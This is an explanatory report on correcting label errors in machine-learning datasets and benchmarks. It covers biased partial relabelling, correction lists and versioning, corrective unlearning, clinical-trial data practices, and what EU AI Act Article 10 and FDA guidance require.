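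Correcting a test set can upset the balance between answers. *RePOPE* (2025) corrects POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether a certain object is in a picture, and drops the ambiguous questions. "Yes" and "no" are then no longer equally common, which can bias the accuracy scores. If 60% of the correct answers are "no", a model that always answers "no" scores 60%. Averaging its accuracy on the "yes" questions with its accuracy on the "no" questions lowers that score to 50%.

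Dropping the records that models get right leaves a higher share of errors among the rest, as in Humanity's Last Exam. Guo (2026) measured this effect in *Hard or Mislabeled?* by running 66 image classifiers on ImageNet's test photographs. According to the 2026 relabelling, 11.1% of all the photographs had wrong labels, compared with 61% of those that all 66 classifiers got wrong. Checking the labels of the remaining records solves the problem without making the test easy. Guo took the photographs that at least 50 classifiers got wrong and kept the 444 whose labels two separate relabellings had confirmed. Other models classified only 44% of these correctly.

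Replacing one label with another achieves little when a record has several correct labels. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) reports that roughly 40% of the photographs in 625 relabelled ImageNet categories have more than one correct label.

Lowering a record's weight is an option for training data that nobody has time to check. The software multiplies the record's loss by a number between 0 and 1, so a record with weight 0.3 has 30% of its usual influence. *Step-E* (2025) describes an extreme version that gives the highest-loss records a weight of zero as training proceeds. On CIFAR-100 with human labels, of which about 40% were wrong, this raised accuracy by more than seven points and worked better than filtering the data once.

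### Correcting only where a model disagrees

Reviewers often save time by checking only the records on which a model disagrees with the stored label. This can make a test unfair even if the reviewers never make a mistake.

Suppose a test has 10,000 scanned pages, each a letter or a memo, and 1,000 of the labels are wrong. Models A and B each classify 9,000 pages correctly, but they make different mistakes, and both repeat 600 of the wrong labels. Both score 92% when graded against the original labels. The maintainers then review the 800 pages on which model A disagrees with the label.

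| Pages | Number | Label after the review | Counted as right for A | Counted as right for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label correct | 9,000 | Unchanged | 8,600 | 8,600 |
| Label wrong, both models right | 200 | Corrected | 200 | 200 |
| Label wrong, only A right | 200 | Corrected | 200 | 0 |
| Label wrong, only B right | 200 | Still wrong | 200 | 0 |
| Label wrong, both models wrong | 400 | Still wrong | 400 | 400 |
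| Total | 10,000 | | 9,600 | 9,200 |

Model A now scores 96% and model B 92%, although both are right on 90% of the pages. Every change was correct, and the number of wrong labels fell from 1,000 to 600. But model A repeats all 600 remaining errors and is marked correct on each. Reviewing the pages on which *either* model disagrees with the label would give both a score of 94%, which is fair to A and B but not to a third model with different mistakes.

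Researchers who evaluate medical tests use the term "discrepant resolution" for rechecking only the cases where two tests disagree, and the FDA advises against it in its guidance on diagnostic tests. In the agency's example, a new test and an older one agree on 211 of 220 patients (95.9%). A reference test matches the new test on eight of the other nine, so the agreement seems to rise to 219 of 220 (99.5%). However, both tests were wrong about seven of the patients on whom they agreed, so the new test was right about only 212 (96.4%). Even settling the disagreements by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement, because reviewing only the disagreements can remove some but cannot add any.

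The remedy is to check some of the agreements too. *Some issues in resolution using an imperfect gold standard* develops statistical methods for applying the reference test to all disagreements and a random sample of agreements. Another option is to report the extra checks without changing any results. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test settled 86 disagreements and matched the new system in 55, but the researchers did not reclassify any results.

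The maintainers of the letters and memos can detect the bias by having reviewers label a random sample of 500 of the 10,000 pages without seeing the stored labels, the models' answers or which pages someone has already checked. On average, the reviewers find 30 labels that are still wrong. Model A repeats all 30 errors, while model B repeats 20 and is right on the other ten pages. If the correction had favoured neither model, pages where only A is right would be about as common among these errors as pages where only B is right, and the chance of B being the one that is right on all ten would be about 1 in 1,000. Judged by the reviewers' labels, each model is right on about 450 of the 500 pages, or 90%.

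Reviewers should not see suggested labels, because people tend to confirm suggestions. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* measures this tendency by comparing ordinary annotations with a small set that people made without suggestions. The tendency was evident in the Pascal VOC photographs and in pictures of kitchen objects, but weak or absent in KITTI, a collection of street scenes.

Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Reliable Dermatology Evaluation Benchmarks*, chose not to correct the labels in six collections of skin images. Software had chosen the images for review, so corrections would have favoured models similar to that software. Some diagnoses came from laboratory examination of tissue, and a doctor who sees only the photograph has no good basis for overruling them. The team instead published an estimate of the label errors, about 1% in two of the collections.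 It also removed duplicates and irrelevant images, but only when all three experts agreed.

### Getting corrections into copies

A published list of corrections lets people fix copies of the data that the original maintainers don't control. Each line should give the record's permanent number, the old value, the new value, the reason and the date. Including the old value helps prevent new errors, because software can check that a record still holds that value before changing it. With this check, the software skips records that someone has already corrected, and it can report any that differ in some other way.

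Such a list also works when the data themselves can't be shared freely. Gröger and colleagues published lists of the image files to use, not the images. Guo plans to release a program that lets anyone with access to the 2026 labels build corrected answers for 5,464 photographs in ImageNet-Hard, a test partly derived from ImageNet. Guo had to compare thumbnails to find the original of each photograph, and about a fifth of the matches were altered copies. Permanent record numbers that stay with a photograph when someone copies it would make this step unnecessary.

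A version number identifies the labels behind a result, and a change log records how they differ from earlier ones. Longjohn and colleagues also recommend giving every dataset a permanent identifier, such as a DOI, which journal articles commonly have. Kaggle and Hugging Face, another large collection of datasets, already offer DOIs. If papers cite the identifier, maintainers can find out who used a faulty version. If a dataset is withdrawn, its identifier should still lead to a page about it that includes the reasons. The website Papers with Code, for example, put a warning on its page for Tiny Images.

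The evidence on whether users adopt corrections is mostly discouraging, but it consists of examples rather than counts of people who switched. The corrected German Credit data and ImageNet labels have not replaced the old ones. People did use the cleaned-up versions of MS-Celeb-1M, perhaps because cleaner training data can improve a researcher's own model right away. OpenML counts how often people download each dataset and use it in experiments, so its operators could measure how many users move to a new version. They could also make the corrected version the default download.

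### Keeping old and new scores comparable

Guo recommends reporting the scores on the original and the corrected labels side by side. The results for the best model on the ImageNet part of ImageNet-Hard show why the scoring rule needs explaining as well:

| Accepted answers | Photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | All | 62.5% |
| Original and new | All | 70.5% |
| Original | Only those with an object from ImageNet's categories | 64.3% |
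| New only | Only those with an object from ImageNet's categories | 65.3% |

Accepting the new answers in addition to the old ones raises the score by 8.0 points, but this rule can only raise scores, because a model still gets credit for repeating a wrong label. When only the new answers count, the gain is 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.2 to 2.2. The model gains credit for 26% of its former mistakes but loses credit for 13% of its former successes, because those answers named objects that aren't in the picture. Dropping photographs also raises the score, from 62.5% to 64.3%, before anyone changes a label. Maintainers should therefore report the effect of dropping records separately from the effect of changing labels.

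The strict rule moved the top ten models by at most two places. If the original teams published their models' answers to every record, anyone can rescore those older models by comparing the answers with the new labels, without running the models again.

### Correcting a model that has already learned the errors

Correcting a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. The most thorough remedy is to retrain them without the faulty records. Corrective unlearning tries to remove the records' effect from a trained model with less computation. de Santana and Cordeiro compared retraining with five such methods on Food-101N, a set of 310,009 food photographs with about 20% wrong labels.

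| Method | Accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 71.3% | – |
| Retrain without the suspect records | 74.2% | 422 |
| Give the suspect records random labels and train briefly | 73.1% | 41 |
| SalUn: change mainly the parameters most affected by the suspect records | 72.9% | 45 |
| Train briefly on the other records | 72.8% | 36 |
| MUNBa: balance forgetting against keeping other knowledge | 72.8% | 91 |
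| Push the model away from the suspect labels | 71.2% | 9 |

Random labels work because they break the model's link between a photograph and its wrong label. This method achieved about 60% of the gain from retraining in a tenth of the time. The researchers ran each method only once, so the small differences among the middle four mean little.

The dataset came with a list of suspect records, but developers usually know about only some of the bad records. An auditor who checks 500 of 40,000 records at random finds about 1% of the errors. Confident learning found less than a quarter of the errors in the tobacco documents.

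In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when only some of the bad training data has been identified. They added a few white pixels to 500 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photographs and gave all 500 the same label, so the model learned to give that label to any picture with those pixels. Retraining without the identified photographs made no difference when fewer than 80% of the 500 had been identified. At 80%, 100 bad photographs remain in the training data, and all of them are examples of the same simple rule.

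In another test, the researchers swapped the labels of half the cats and half the dogs. The more of these errors they identified, the more retraining helped. Ordinary labelling mistakes are probably more like this case, so correcting even some of them is worthwhile. But errors with a distinctive pattern, likely including the mislabelled placeholder pages in the tobacco documents, may behave like the white pixels.

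A method called selective synaptic dampening weakens the parameters that matter much more for the known bad records than for the rest. It removed the effect of the white pixels when only 10% of the bad photographs were known. However, it did not correct the cat and dog errors, and in the pixel test it lowered accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs by 8.9 points.

*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to handle both kinds of error. The method first adds spare capacity to the network and makes the original part forget the known bad records. It then trains the enlarged network on all the data, but steers the known bad records into the spare part, in the hope that similar undiscovered ones will end up there too. Finally, it deletes the spare part. The researchers tested it on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 bad records, which had random wrong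 labels, swapped labels or a planted pattern. The table shows results averaged over these three types of bad record and over tests in which between 10% and 100% of the bad records were known.

| | Correct on the bad records | Correct on clean test pictures |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 35.3% | 89.9% |
| Retraining without the known bad records | 53.6% | 90.5% |
| REM | 81.2% | 90.5% |

REM did much better than retraining, but the model was still wrong on almost a fifth of the bad records. These tests also used small image classifiers. Schoepf and colleagues cite research in which methods that erased false knowledge from a language model could fail to restore what it had known before. Such a model might stop repeating a false statement without giving the correct one.

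When developers know the right answer, they can try to edit a single fact in a model by changing selected parameters. For instance, they might correct the model's answer about how long a directive requires employers to keep records from one year to two. Goel and colleagues mention editing as an option when people can supply the correct data, but they did not test it. A good test would include rewordings of the question, questions about consequences, such as whether an employer may destroy a record after 18 months, and unrelated questions, whose answers should stay the same.

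Each edit to a model targets one fact, so editing does little about false statements that nobody has identified. If the system looks a fact up in a retrieval corpus, correcting the document and rebuilding the index is usually simpler than editing the model, and the developer can check the correction by reading the passage.

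## Which clinical-trial rules could apply to AI datasets, and what does the law already require?

*Development and Validation of ML-DQA* (2022) reports that clinical researchers are wary of data collected for another purpose, such as hospital records, while machine learning researchers eagerly use it to develop programs. The paper also describes five machine learning projects in healthcare that used data checks from clinical research. Clinical trials are also starting to use data collected for other purposes, and Annex 2 of the ICH guideline covers this use, according to EMA.

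| | Clinical trials | Inherited AI datasets | Does the trial rule transfer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source record | Patient's chart or instrument reading | Often none | Only where a source exists |
| Responsible party | The sponsor | Often nobody after release | Yes, but someone must take over later |
| Time of checks | During the trial | Often years after release | Only to new data |
| Error limits | Sponsor sets them in advance | Auditors report a rate afterwards | Yes, for each stated use |
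| Changes | Dated and traceable | Often silent | Yes |
| Weight of errors | Critical data get the most attention | All errors usually count equally | Only once the use is known |

### Source records for web data

Although a collection of billions of web pages has no patient charts to check it against, as a clinical trial does, some of its text has an official source, and the institutions responsible often publish corrections that software can read. The EU's legal website links its laws to their corrections, the publisher of the Internet's technical standards lists confirmed errors, and the article registry Crossref lists retractions.

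Gracia searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two large collections of web pages for training language models, for errors that have been corrected in EU law and Internet standards. At least 124 of 1,764 errors in EU law (7.0%) and at least 60 of 2,321 errors in Internet standards (2.6%) still appeared uncorrected. One of those standards gives a setting the number 51 instead of 53. For 113 of the 124 legal errors, the faulty page was not on an EU website, so correcting the official sites would not remove those errors.

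Gracia also showed five language models the original and corrected versions of 59 legal passages and asked which one applied. Without further information, the models chose the corrected version 53% of the time, barely better than chance. When each version had a date and a note identifying it as the original or a correction, the four larger models were right 99–100% of the time and the smallest was right 65% of the time. The note makes the answer almost obvious, and nobody has tested whether such notes help in training data. Still, the result is a good reason to store correction notices with the documents in a retrieval corpus.

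Most web pages have no official corrections. If the collection includes a page's address and date, an auditor can compare the stored text with the original page, but that doesn't show whether the page is true. Photographs have a similar problem. The closest thing to a source record for a photograph's label is each annotator's original answer, with the instructions and the date. Even basic information about annotators is often missing. Longjohn and colleagues cite a survey of over 100 papers introducing image datasets, 36.6% of which didn't describe the annotators at all.

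The trial rule works best for copies and derived datasets, because the earlier dataset can serve as the source. *A Multimodal Type 2 Diabetes Registry on DHIS2* (2026) describes software that compared every stored value in a registry of diabetes patients with its source. It also counted entries without a source and source records without an entry, because two empty columns would otherwise count as a perfect match. For hourly glucose values, the software reused the code that had filled the registry, so it couldn't detect mistakes in that code. The researchers therefore recalculated these values for 200 randomly chosen participants with a separately written program. Comparing PMLB's copy of the heart disease data with its source would show that PMLB had subtracted 1 from every chest-pain code, but not that the original documentation was wrong.

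### Who is responsible, and when they check

Unlike a trial's sponsor, the makers of a dataset can usually abandon it. Some voluntarily commit to maintaining theirs. *WirelessMathBench-XL* (2025), a set of mathematical questions about wireless communication, has a named maintainer, a public list of corrections and a promise of at least three years of upkeep. At each major version, the maintainers will check again whether the questions have leaked into public training data. That is better than usual, but errors can last much longer than three years. The documentation of the heart data has been wrong for at least 36. Someone has to take over when the original maintainer stops, and the natural candidate is the repository that distributes the dataset.

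The rule of checking data early is harder to apply to AI datasets. A monitor who finds a blood pressure of 124 in the database and 142 in the chart can ask the nurse about it while the trial is still running. Nobody can now ask the crowd workers who labelled ImageNet more than a decade ago why they chose a particular label. The rule therefore applies only to new datasets and new batches. For older data, Pattabhi sensibly suggests that when a variable's effect contradicts settled knowledge in the field, researchers should instead check the data before trying to explain the finding.

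### Limits and weights when nobody knows the future use

Setting an error limit before an audit is easy, since the owner only has to write down a number. But people may later use the data for purposes the makers never imagined, and an error rate that is acceptable for one purpose can be far too high for another. A 2% error rate may do little harm in training data but makes a test nearly useless for comparing two models whose scores differ by half a point.

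A dataset's maker should set an error limit for each stated use, and anyone who adopts the data for a new purpose should set another. The maker then doesn't have to predict every use. The new user has to do some checking, but knows best which mistakes would matter.

Weighting errors by their consequences raises the same difficulty. Suppose an audit of 1,000 skin images finds 5 melanomas labelled harmless and 15 harmless moles labelled melanoma, an error rate of 2%. A developer of a screening program might count each missed melanoma as 1 and each false alarm as 0.1, for a total of 6.5. A researcher studying unnecessary operations might reverse the weights and get 15.5. Neither could calculate their total from the error rate alone. If auditors publish how often each label was mistaken for each other label, later users can apply their own weights, as ATLAS does when the use is known.

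### Traceable changes

Almost all of the rule on traceable changes could apply to AI datasets, because software can do most of the work it requires. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository of AI test results that never overwrites a record. A correction becomes a new record, and the old and new records link to each other. A retracted record stays in place with a warning and the reason for the retraction, so people can still reproduce analyses that used it. These rules are untested, because the repository hasn't yet had a dispute over its data.

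This can't apply to everything. If people in a photograph never consented to its use, the maintainers may have to delete it, but they can still keep the record number and the reason for the deletion.

A log of changes also doesn't make the data correct. The FDA expects data on drug manufacturing to be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original and accurate. *Proof-Gated Publication* (2026) proposes that an independent notary digitally sign the exact contents of a dataset, and argues that this fits these principles. The signature can prove who published which file and when, and that nobody has altered it since. But it doesn't establish that the data is accurate, because the notary signs any wrong labels along with the right ones.

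### What an audit would cost

Cost is a serious objection to checking every record, but a much weaker one to checking a sample. The table shows what the 864 checks in the earlier example would cost, which is enough checks to estimate an error rate of 10% to within 2 percentage points. The costs are based on review times from three studies and assume that reviewers earn $60 an hour.

| What the reviewer checks | Time per check | Time for 864 checks | Cost |
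|---|---|---|---|
| An ImageNet photograph | 67 seconds | 16 hours | $1,000 |
| A statement in Wikipedia | 6.5 minutes | 94 hours | $5,600 |
| A trial patient's file | 2.6 hours | 2,250 hours | $135,000 |

These figures include only one reviewer's time. Writing definitions, testing reviewers and getting second opinions could easily double them. Even so, cost is a weak excuse for not auditing a popular set of photographs, though a better one for data that only specialists can check. Correcting a whole dataset can also cost far more than estimating its error rate.

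### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems, and Article 10 covers their data. According to the European Commission's page *Article 10*, the datasets for training, validating (tuning during development) and testing such a system must be "relevant, sufficiently representative, and to the best extent possible, free of errors". They must also be as complete as possible in view of the system's intended purpose. The Commission's short summary on the same page omits "to the best extent possible", which makes the duty sound stricter than it is.

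The article also requires suitable practices for labelling, cleaning and updating data, recording their origin, and identifying gaps. Its wording on errors covers labels, as the law's explanatory Recital 67 confirms. But the article doesn't mention documents that a system looks up when it answers, so it probably doesn't cover a retrieval corpus unless developers also use that corpus for training or testing.

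The wording on errors changed during drafting. The Commission's first proposal required datasets to be "free of errors and complete". Most large datasets cannot meet that standard, and no sample could prove that one did. Another draft, quoted by Baker Botts, used the phrase "appropriately vetted for errors", which would at least have made clear that someone has to check. Under the final wording, a company that checked 100 records and one that checked 10,000 could both claim to have done their best.

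No company has to comply with Article 10 yet. It was due to apply to many systems from August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it, partly because the technical standards were late. The National Law Review gives examples of the systems covered.

| High-risk system | When Article 10 applies |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement | From 2 December 2027 |
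| Part of certain regulated products, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
| Intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, even if already on the market |

A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 can stay on the market without meeting Article 10, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. If retraining on corrected labels counted as a significant change, the company would take on all the new duties by fixing its data, which would discourage it from doing so.

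Article 10 has other limits. Machinery now falls under separate rules, and the Commission must add comparable requirements to them by August 2028. By August 2027, the Commission must also specify where other product laws already give equal protection, and it may then limit parts of Article 10 for those products. The Article 10 duty falls on the company that provides the high-risk system, so the maintainers of a public research dataset don't take on that duty just because someone downloads the dataset.

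### Standards and medical regulators

Once the EU has listed a European standard in its Official Journal, companies that follow it can be presumed to comply with the AI Act requirements it covers. ISO/IEC 5259, an international series on data quality for analytics and machine learning, covers terminology, quality measures, management and governance. It gives companies a common way to measure and manage data quality but lets them set their own targets. Following an international standard creates no such presumption unless the EU has listed it.

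In the United States, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. *FDA issues Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions draft guidance* (DLA Piper, 2025) lists data quality among the draft's main concerns. The final version is on the FDA's list of planned guidance, and *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for fiscal 2027. In August 2026, the FDA also asked for comments on how to regulate devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026).

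The FDA's final guidance of August 2025 on changes to AI devices comes closest to a trial's preset limits. As Ballard Spahr (2025) explains, a company can submit a plan that describes future updates, how it will test them and what results they must achieve. If the FDA authorizes the plan, the company can release those updates without a new application, unless they miss the preset criteria. The guidance is nonbinding (Congressional Research Service, *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*), and the company proposes the criteria itself.

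Wrong test labels can undermine such criteria. If an update must reach 96% accuracy and 5% of the test labels are wrong, a perfect model scores 95% and fails, but a model that has learned some of the same mistakes may pass.

The EU has also drafted Annex 22, a set of rules for AI in drug manufacturing. The draft excludes generative AI and was still not in force in August 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026).

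None of Article 10, ISO/IEC 5259 or the FDA's guidance on device changes sets a maximum share of wrong labels, a minimum number of records to check, or a required width for confidence intervals. Regulators could require developers to set their own limits in advance, as ICH does with trial sponsors. Regulators would then not have to find one number that suits both skin images and credit records.

### Repositories as stewards

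Longjohn and colleagues want dataset repositories to review datasets before release, in addition to the measures mentioned earlier, such as named contacts and version numbers. General repositories rarely have experts in every subject, so they could send datasets to outside specialists, for example through the Data Curation Network. Volunteer editors could find reviewers, as they do at some scientific journals. Repositories that meet a common standard could earn a certificate like CoreTrustSeal, which already exists for data repositories.

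The proposal comes from people who help run the UCI repository, and the US National Science Foundation (NSF) partly funded their work. The NSF also has a programme that supports data repositories, and the US National Institutes of Health is paying more attention to data sharing. Other repositories may be less keen, since some see themselves as storage providers. Longjohn and colleagues admit it is unclear what would persuade repositories, dataset makers and users to take part on a large scale.

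They don't estimate the cost, which would depend mainly on how many datasets are reviewed. A repository that received 1,000 datasets a year and spent ten hours reviewing each would need about six full-time reviewers. Reviewing only the 50 most downloaded datasets, which would almost certainly include the heart data, would take 500 hours, or less than a third of one person's working year. Most users would benefit from this smaller programme, because downloads tend to concentrate on a few popular datasets.

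### Independent auditors

Longjohn and colleagues note that many critics of machine learning data want a third party, separate from the data's makers and users, to step in. They have repositories in mind, but a repository that reviews its own collection is less independent than the auditors of a clinical trial.

EU law provides for something similar in a few cases. Approved outside bodies will assess some high-risk systems, including their compliance with Article 10, before they go on sale. Among the listed uses, however, the 2026 regulation's codes for these bodies cover only biometric systems, such as those that identify people at a distance. Companies that sell hiring or credit systems will generally assess their own compliance. Because the outside bodies assess finished systems, they won't certify a public dataset that a hundred companies might use.

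An auditor who works for the dataset's owner has a reason to keep the owner happy. Research funders could avoid this by choosing and paying the auditor themselves. Setting aside 1% of a $600,000 grant would provide $6,000, about enough for the Wikipedia-style audit in the cost table.
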